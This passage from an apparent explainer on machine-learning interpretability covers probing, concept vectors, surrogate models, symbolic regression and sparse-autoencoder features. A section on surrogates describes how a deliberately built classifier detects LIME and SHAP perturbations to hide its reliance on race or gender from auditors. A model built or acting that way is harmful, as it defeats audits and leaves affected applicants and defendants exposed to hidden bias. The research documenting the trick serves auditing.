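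One weakness of this score is that the eighth photograph, at 0.02, counts as much as the third, at 1.1. A slightly different *v* could push the eighth below zero and lower the score to 0.7. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) finds that adding random examples makes the scores more stable only up to a point, and attributes the remaining variation to borderline inputs like this one.

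### Decoded, represented, used

Analysts who find a direction for a concept often make three different claims as if they were one:

- The concept can be *decoded*: a probe reads it from the activations of new inputs.
- The model *represents* the concept as one variable: a single direction carries it.
- The model *uses* the concept for this output: changing it would change the output.

Decoding does not establish the second claim. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a probe, deleted the directions it relied on, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They had to delete 36 directions to erase a yes-or-no property, whether a word starts a phrase. Some of these directions may have carried properties that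 only correlate with phrase starts, but no single direction held all the information.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a clear example of the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. Huang and Chang trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. The model cuts each picture into patches and, at every layer, computes an activation for each patch and a separate summary activation for the whole picture. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the activation of a patch containing a shape.

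Researchers intervene with *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Huang and Chang took a picture with two shapes and a copy with one of them removed. They copied the remaining shape's activation from the first run into the second. In the final layers, the answer stayed at one, so the model was not using the count that the probe had read there. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer from one to two, although probes read the count poorly from those image patches. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the model moves the count into the summary activation in the middle layers and afterwards ignores the copies left in the patches.

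Deleting a concept is another such intervention. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about phrase starts from BERT's last layer, its accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%, even though a probe had identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy (always guessing the more common label gives 59%). Erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information. A deletion that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold another copy of the concept elsewhere. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, switched off fifteen features that responded selectively to particular names, and a small language model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts.

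A model can carry information it doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task, yet probes still detected it with about 80% accuracy. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When models started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy was only 60–63%, where guessing gives 50%.

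Even a direction that affects the output may consist mostly of parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among the features that the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of the probe's other top features flipped 6%, and removing as many random features flipped 1%.

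TCAV gives evidence about whether a model uses a concept, because it measures how the output responds to a tiny push along the concept's direction. It cannot show that the direction represents the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. The concept "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". But the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images correctly, so it very likely did not rely on colour. The vector for "red" had picked up some of "triangle". A TCAV score also describes a class rather than a single image. To claim that stripes decided the classification of the fifth zebra photograph, whose sensitivity was negative, an analyst would have to remove the stripes from that photograph, or from its activation, and run the model again.

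### How much the probe learns by itself

Claims that a concept can be decoded need checking, because a flexible probe with enough training data may learn the task itself, using the activations only to tell inputs apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. Their *control task* gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label from the same 45 part-of-speech categories and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be number 17. No model could have learned these labels from language, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

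| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The control task shows how much the second probe can memorise. Without it, the two probes look equally good. Cutting the second probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely affected its accuracy. The control task also changes comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may therefore come from word identities being easier to read there.

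*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this one. In real language "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation and the task hardly resembles the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that its own probe scored lowest on selectivity, contrary to the results of its other tests.

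A control works best when it targets a shortcut the probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would fix a failed answer when copied into another run. Activations from early positions in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control.

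### Three overlooked factors

A probe also depends on its *probe dataset*, the collection of inputs with concept labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues took a model that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once using labelled photographs from ADE20k and once using labelled photographs from Pascal.

The explanations differed sharply between the two collections. A simple method that predicts the model's answer from the objects in a picture explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal. A method that labels single neurons gave very different names to 60 of 123 neurons. It labeled one neuron "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted concept vectors for 32 concepts. The vectors worked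 well as probes on both collections, yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The researchers suspect differences in content, such as dogs appearing in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were generally harder to learn than the classes they were used to explain. If a model recognises a bathroom by its shower and toilet, those objects should instead be easier to learn than "bathroom". The team trained linear classifiers for the concepts on a standard image network's activations and compared them with classifiers for the scenes, using average precision adjusted for how common each label was. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For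 bird photographs, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and every concept in its explanation scored lower, from toilet at 39.9% to screen door at 9.6%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strong, since Huang and Chang's model used patches in its middle layers even though probes read the count from them poorly. Still, a direction is poor evidence about screen doors if it comes from a probe that barely detects them.

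The third factor is the reader. The researchers recruited 125 people online, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Each person looked at ten pictures and guessed which of four scenes the model had predicted for each. The concept groups also ticked the concepts present in each picture, while a comparison group saw example pictures for each scene instead. For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene implied by their ticks was correct.

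| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants then chose between explanations of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the model more often. Of these, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers derive an upper limit of 32 from these choices, far below the hundreds of concepts in many existing explanations. The limit is based on preference and effort. Predictions were no worse with 32 concepts than with 16, and nobody had to work through 64. The researchers expect that developers looking for a fault might accept longer lists.

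### What later work has changed

Later studies confirm that the data affect the result, and some suggest fixes. Nicolson and colleagues showed that the choice of layer also affects it. In their artificial images, the concept "cross" appeared to count towards a class in one layer and against it in the next, although probes detected shapes well in both. They recommend fitting vectors at several layers and checking whether vectors for related concepts overlap.

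Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested how the images used to probe a model affect the result, in a case where the correct answer was known. They trained a skin cancer model on images without a certain microscope artefact, so the model could not have learned to rely on it. They then probed the model with sets of images in which they had added the artefact to more and more of the melanomas. As the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose, the artefact's share of the probe scores rose to as much as 12%, because the probe was measuring a pattern in the researchers' own images.

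Their remedy, ICON, considers all the concepts and the outcome together. It splits the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts, assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor, and measures how much remains unexplained. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the model's last two layers to the artefact. For a model that estimates age from brain scans, probes ranked employment status second, after age, while ICON attributed almost no variation to it. A separate statistical test found no significant dependence on employment once age and the other leading concepts were known. In a model that predicts binge drinking from scans, ICON identified the participant's sex as a contributor. When the researchers retrained that model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

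ICON still observes without intervening, and Rane and colleagues advise following it with targeted tests of this kind. Like a linear probe, it can miss a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly. And if the lender's staff leave "postcode" off their list, ICON will attribute some of the variation due to postcode to "income" and report the rest as variation not tied to any named concept.

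## Fitting readable rules to a model's behaviour

Probes and ICON need a model's activations, which a regulator, or a lender that rents its model from a supplier, may not have access to. But both can submit applications to the model and record its decisions. An analyst can use enough pairs of applications and decisions to fit a *surrogate*, a simple, readable model that imitates the complex one. The analyst has to choose which inputs to submit, how complex the surrogate can be, and how to measure its *fidelity*, which is how closely it agrees with the original.

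### A decision tree for the whole model

A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows such a tree from a neural network's answers, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their true labels with its predictions.
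2. At the branch under construction, invent further examples until there are at least 1,000, and let the network label them. Each must fit the answers that lead to this branch, such as "income below £30,000". TREPAN draws every other value at random from that input's range in the training data.
3. Add the question that best separates the network's classes. It may take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"
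4. Continue at the branch with the highest value of *reach* × (1 − *fidelity*). Reach is the share of examples that arrive there, and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network agree.
5. Stop when nearly all examples at a branch belong to one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the tests.

In step 4, a branch that receives 40% of examples with 80% agreement scores 0.08, so it takes precedence over one that receives 10% with 50% agreement, which scores 0.05. Step 2 gives TREPAN an advantage over ordinary tree algorithms, which have few examples left in the lower branches.

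| Task | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree (C4.5) | TREPAN tree | TREPAN's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On that task, the extracted tree's prediction also differed from the network's for one DNA sequence in seven.

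### A linear fit for one decision

A refused applicant cares about one decision, and a surrogate can be much simpler if it only has to hold nearby. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built on this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME creates variants *z* of the input, records the model's output *f*(*z*) for each, and fits a linear model *g* that minimises

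Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²).

Here *D* is the distance between the variant and the original, so closer variants get more weight, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The analyst also limits *g* to *K* inputs so that a person can read the result.

The applicant from the postcode case earns £21,000 and asks for a £15,000 loan. An analyst creates variants by switching the income to £60,000, the postcode to one across the river, the loan to £5,000, or any combination of these. The analyst sets *D*² to the number of switches and chooses σ so that each switch halves a variant's weight.

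| Income | Postcode | Loan | Weight | Model's refusal probability | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £21,000 | original | £15,000 | 1 | 90% | 91% |
| £60,000 | original | £15,000 | 1/2 | 84% | 83% |
| £21,000 | across river | £15,000 | 1/2 | 21% | 19% |
| £21,000 | original | £5,000 | 1/2 | 87% | 87% |
| £60,000 | across river | £15,000 | 1/4 | 9% | 11% |
| £60,000 | original | £5,000 | 1/4 | 81% | 79% |
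| £21,000 | across river | £5,000 | 1/4 | 15% | 15% |
| £60,000 | across river | £5,000 | 1/8 | 3% | 7% |

With every combination present and these weights, the fitted effect of each item is the difference between two weighted averages. The average refusal probability is 87% with the original postcode and 15% with the other, a difference of 72 points. The full fit, in percentage points, is

refusal = 7 + 72 × postcode + 8 × income + 4 × loan,

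where each item is 1 if it keeps its original value and 0 if the analyst switched it. This supports the sentence "For applications close to this one, the postcode adds about 72 points to the chance of refusal, the low income about 8 and the size of the loan about 4." It doesn't support a claim about other applicants, or about an income of £30,000, which the analyst never tried.

Real runs use thousands of random variants. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that the fitting adds. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable classifiers of product reviews. These classifiers used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. The researchers also deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing the image regions LIME highlighted, 10 of 27 graduate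 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

LIME's linear fit works less well when the model's output curves sharply even close to the original input. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) tests a variant that replaces the linear fit with a formula. This variant matched the model more closely than LIME on eight data sets.

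### Formulas

The search for such a formula is called *symbolic regression*. A widely used program, PySR, starts with several populations of formulas. It repeatedly picks a few, copies a good one, and changes an operation or swaps parts with another formula. For each level of complexity, which counts the operations, variables and constants, it keeps the formula with the smallest error. It then recommends the formula *j* with the highest

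score = −log(error<sub>*j*</sub> / error<sub>*j*−1</sub>) / (complexity<sub>*j*</sub> − complexity<sub>*j*−1</sub>),

which rewards a large proportional drop in error for each added symbol.

*The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) used PySR on networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collider. The networks estimate whether a quark or a gluon started the jet. For a network that received only the number of particles *n*, the search found these formulas among others:

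| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.7/*n* | 0.029 | 0.53 |
| 4 | tanh(22.3/*n*) | 0.0169 | 0.54 |
| 5 | tanh(850.9/*n*²) | 0.0009 | 2.93 |

The function tanh keeps the result below 1, as a probability requires. PySR's rule selects the third formula, since no later step in the search gained as much per symbol. The physicists chose one of complexity 9, whose probabilities were better calibrated. All of these formulas rank the jets in the same order, so they have the same chance, 0.839, of scoring a random quark jet higher than a random gluon jet. This chance is a common measure of accuracy, but it would not have helped the physicists choose.

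The permitted operations also shape the result. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the arithmetic of a small language model. For the product of two numbers *a* and *b*, PySR recommended

*b* × (*a* + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin *a*)),

which is close to *ab* for most numbers. The formula suggests small systematic errors, but it is no evidence that the model computes a sine. The search could use one only because the researchers had allowed it.

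### Matching outputs, different reasons

The jet physicists searched five times for a formula to match a network with seven inputs. All five formulas were as accurate as the network, at 0.874, but they differed algebraically. One had a separate term for the number of particles, while another multiplied that number by several other measurements. At most one of them could describe the network's calculation, and we can't tell from their accuracy which one, if any, does.

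When two inputs always vary together, a surrogate can match the model's every decision while using an input the model ignores. Suppose the lender's model refuses everyone from eleven postcode districts, and one branch office handles all applications from those districts and no others. The surrogate "refuse if the application came through that branch" then agrees with the model on every record, although the model never uses the branch. An auditor who trusts the surrogate will investigate the branch's staff and leave the postcode rule in place.

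Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still be misleading. They then built a bail model that used race and gender, and a surrogate that left both out and used features such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw the surrogate as when they saw the model's actual rules.

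Only an application that pairs one of the eleven districts with a different branch could distinguish the two rules. TREPAN and LIME can create such applications because they vary inputs separately. But no real application looks like these, and a dishonest developer can exploit the difference. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a classifier that detects whether a record is real or an artificial variant. It decides real cases by race or gender alone, and artificial ones by something harmless. (SHAP is a related method that assigns each input a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction.)

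The team tested this on data about criminal defendants, crime rates and loans. When one harmless input served as a decoy, LIME ranked it first for every test case in the first two data sets and for 91% of the loans. The disguised classifier still decided every real case as the openly biased one did. SHAP was harder to fool. In the data on defendants, it failed to rank race first in 84% of cases with one decoy and 67% with two. The trick failed when the detector could not tell real records from variants, so an auditor should submit realistic variants. That brings back the earlier problem, because the postcode and the branch always go together in realistic applications.

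Unrealistic variants can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. In the jet study, SHAP counted narrowness as evidence for a gluon, although narrow jets usually come from quarks. SHAP had varied the width without varying the number of particles, which normally changes with width.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist, concludes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models from the start. Her argument runs as follows:

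1. If a surrogate agreed with the model everywhere, it could replace the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. A surrogate that people use alongside the original must therefore be wrong somewhere. With 90% agreement, it is wrong in one case out of ten.
3. Users can't tell which cases those are, so they can't rely on the explanation of any particular case.
4. Even where the outputs agree, the surrogate may use different inputs. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record could have an accurate surrogate that uses race, since the three are correlated.
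5. Where the data consist of meaningful items such as age or debt, readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones.
6. High-stakes decisions should therefore rely on readable models.

To support the fifth premise, Rudin compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, with three rules that an algorithm learned from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses over 130 items, yet its error rate in a Florida county was similar to that of the rules. The comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin acknowledges, it would probably be readable if its owner published it. She proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally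 accurate readable model exists.

The first three premises are strong against a surrogate meant to cover every case, but weaker against a narrow claim checked on the model itself, such as "this application succeeds with the other postcode". Rudin considers such claims insufficient too, partly because the smallest change that reverses a decision differs from person to person.

### Where readable models fall short

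The fifth premise is an empirical claim, and it doesn't hold for every task, since no short list of rules can carry on a conversation. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings large gains on images but expects designers to build some readability into those models without losing accuracy. The results so far are mixed. The extracted bottleneck of De Santis and colleagues lost almost seven points on skin lesions. In *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, however, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues trained networks to use few concepts, read logical rules off a table of inputs and outputs, and matched opaque models on four tasks. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) found that deep networks generally made the smallest errors on data about materials and molecules, while the formulas fitted to them were simpler and varied in how closely they matched the networks.

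Others reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Páez (2020) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that approximate models can provide understanding without being literally true, as idealised models do in science. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) apply this to medicine in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, and another in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the model's output alone. They also report studies in which explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse.

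The comparison with science is limited because engineers know roughly where Newton's laws stop being accurate, while a LIME user usually doesn't know where the explanation is wrong. Better diagnoses also don't show that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights showed. A hospital can accept not knowing whether an explanation is faithful if it measures the benefit.

### Current uses

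Surrogates remain a good choice when users can check them against the original model or use them in its place. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses formulas in place of a network that predicts a system's motion, so that a solver can search for conditions under which the system fails. The formulas deviated slightly from the network, but this had little effect on the overall path. An engineer can rerun any failure the solver finds on the original network.

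A surrogate may also cover only part of a model. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) found that formulas worked well for a machine's inertia and potential energy but less well for friction, and favours a hybrid that uses the network for friction.

Scientists also use formulas to look for laws of nature. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, fitted formulas to the individual components of a neural network. They recovered known force laws and found a new formula for the concentration of dark matter, which worked better than the network on unfamiliar data. Tan and colleagues explain that this method depends on designing the network so that each component learns one relationship, since networks otherwise tend to spread a relationship over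 many parts. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful formula from an accurate model is only a hypothesis about nature, because the model may reach the right predictions through a different mechanism from nature's.

Formulas can also show that a model lacks a concept. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that accurately predicted planetary orbits, then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* they report that symbolic regression on the predicted forces produced a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each portion of the data. Forces this far from Newton's are good evidence that the model did not use his law, although matching forces would not have proved that it did.

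## Extracting concepts that nobody named in advance

To find concepts that nobody has thought of, researchers split a model's activations into recurring parts and then name the parts. A surrogate or a probe would not lead the lender to the concept "handled by the branch that lent recklessly" unless someone had already thought of it.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. There can be more directions than neurons with little interference between features, as long as only a few features are present at once.

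A layer might have two neurons and three features, with "French" along (0.6, 0.8), "legal language" along (0.8, −0.6) and "dogs" along (−1, 0). A passage from a French novel might contain the first feature at strength 2, giving the activation (1.2, 1.6). An English contract might contain the second at strength 1, giving (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron is positive for both, so an analyst who collected the passages that activate it would find novels and contracts with nothing in common.

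### The sparse autoencoder

Early methods for image models cut photographs into patches and grouped patches with similar activations, or factorised a large table of activations into a few recurring patterns. For language models, the most common tool is now the *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of network that supplied De Santis and colleagues with concepts for their bottleneck models. Its encoder turns an activation *a* into a list *s* of feature strengths, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation *â*:

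*s* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *a* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), *â* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *s* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both tables and both lists of constants to minimise

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *s*<sub>j</sub>.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every increase in feature strength, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. The developer chooses λ. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

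Suppose training has found the three directions above, the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, and all constants are zero. A French contract with "French" at 2 and "legal language" at 1 has the activation

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1).

The encoder computes

- French: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
- legal language: 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1
- dogs: −1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = −2, which ReLU replaces with 0.

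The decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and recovers (2, 1). The encoder has split one activation into two features, each at its true strength.

The method fails when overlapping features occur together. A French passage about dogs, with both features at strength 1, has the activation (−0.4, 0.8). The encoder outputs only 0.4 for each feature, so the decoder returns (−0.16, 0.32). This interference is milder in a real model with thousands of dimensions, because most directions there are nearly at right angles to each other.

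In practice, dictionaries of features are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model whose activations hold 2,304 numbers. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Training on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

### Naming a feature

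Nobody can label tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers let language models do it. Korznikov and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short description of what they share.
3. Give a second copy of the model only the description and 100 other passages. Half of these activate the feature at varying strengths, and half are random passages that don't.
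4. Ask which passages activate the feature, and score the description by the share of right answers.

Other scoring methods require more detail. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In *fuzzing*, the second model is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In *simulation*, it predicts how strongly each token activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Simulation tests more but takes much more compute.

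Image features can be named without having a model describe the pictures. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) extracts features from CLIP, a vision-language model, and names them by comparing their directions with CLIP's embeddings of a large vocabulary.

A description drawn from the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. Imagine a feature whose top 15 passages are all about dogs, which the first model therefore labels "dogs". A small test might look like this:

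| Passage | Feature strength | Prediction from "dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| The spaniel pulled on its lead. | 9 | active |
| The puppy slept in its basket. | 8 | active |
| The vet weighed the cat. | 4 | inactive |
| Clean the hamster's cage every week. | 2 | inactive |
| Her rabbit needs a vaccination. | 1 | inactive |
| Five passages about tax and football | 0 | inactive |

The label "dogs" gets seven of ten passages right, while "pets" would get all ten. If the tester had used only strong examples, "dogs" would have scored perfectly. "Animals" would also get all ten right, because none of the inactive passages mentions an animal that isn't a pet, such as a lion. To separate "pets" from "animals", a tester has to add near misses like that on purpose.

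Testing with equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes a label look better than it is. Suppose a feature is active in 400 of 100,000 passages, and the second model, using the label, recognises 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It scores 92.5% on the balanced test. On the full collection, it flags 360 passages correctly and 4,980 wrongly, so about one flag in fifteen is right.

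Automatic labels can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that almost perfectly picked out items connected with Italy, but its automatic label described names of researchers and scientific authors. An analyst searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

### From a word to a feature and back

An analyst may start with the word "dog" and look for the feature that matches it best, or start with a feature and look for the word that matches it best. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, treats these as separate tasks and argues that the search from word to feature matters more for removing a concept from an image generator. Baker's method ranks features by how active they are on the part of each picture that shows the object, then looks for the smallest group that still lets a classifier detect the object.

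Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, explain why the two searches can disagree. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. They compare the two sets with the *F1 score*, which is twice the number of shared inputs divided by the sum of the sets' sizes, and equals 1 when the sets are identical.

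Suppose 20 passages mention dogs, and 60 mention pets, including those 20. Feature A is active on 50 of the pet passages, including all 20 about dogs. Feature B is active on just five of the dog passages. The scores for "dog" are

A: 2 × 20 / (20 + 50) = 0.57, B: 2 × 5 / (20 + 5) = 0.40,

so A is the best feature for "dog". But for A, the word "pet" scores 2 × 50 / (60 + 50) = 0.91, so "pet" is the best word for A. If an analyst searches for "dog", finds A and reports that the model has a dog feature, the report will be wrong for every cat.

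Zhang and colleagues looked for such mismatches in 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, using about 169,000 tokens. The human concepts were simple and exact, such as "starts with b" or "starts with st". For each concept, they took the features active on at least 70% of its tokens and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen features closely matched their concept. The feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to track a "b" near the start of a word. Even that description was poor, since a written rule for the feature scored 0.93 on tokens held back for testing but had an F1 score of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. When they went from a human concept to its feature, and then from that feature to the concept that fit it best, they returned to the original concept in 0.3% of cases.

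Some concepts cannot have a single matching feature in a basic sparse autoencoder. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't single out a cluster of activations surrounded by other clusters. Several features together can, because each excludes some of the neighbouring clusters. For one surrounded cluster in artificial data, Zhang and colleagues raised the F1 score from 0.41 with one feature to 0.89 by requiring seven features to be active at once. A search for a single feature that matches a concept can therefore fail even when a combination of features in the dictionary would identify it.

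### Different runs, different features

If a sparse autoencoder recovered the variables that a model really uses, its random starting weights should not matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those starting weights, using the same activations in the same order. They then matched the features of the two runs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

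Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Comparing more runs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One had a good label, with a score of 0.87, describing abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The most similar feature in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. An analyst with only the second run would have had no sign that a feature for court citations could exist.

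Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between runs when training was longer and when the autoencoder used the older ReLU design instead of TopK. They found less agreement with larger dictionaries, so enlarging the dictionary doesn't make the runs converge on one complete list.

Later work suggests that the disagreement is less damaging than these percentages imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features came back either nearly every time or almost never. (The higher figure doesn't contradict the earlier ones, since the model and the dictionary size both differ.)

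They then switched off features of each kind and measured the effect. They switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more. The unstable features mostly tracked superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

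Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each run, although their individual directions differed. Similarly, three perpendicular arrows span ordinary space, and they still do after a rotation that leaves none of them close to any of the original arrows. A label for one unstable feature therefore describes a direction that a particular training run happened to produce. An analyst can guard against this by training several autoencoders and reporting only features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the most reproducible features of many runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

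### Readable features in random networks

If good labels show that a model has learned meaningful concepts, features from an untrained model should not receive good labels. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and spread, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

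In the largest model, label scores for the trained and random networks largely overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random networks' scores differed more in small models, which is consistent with an earlier finding that label scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

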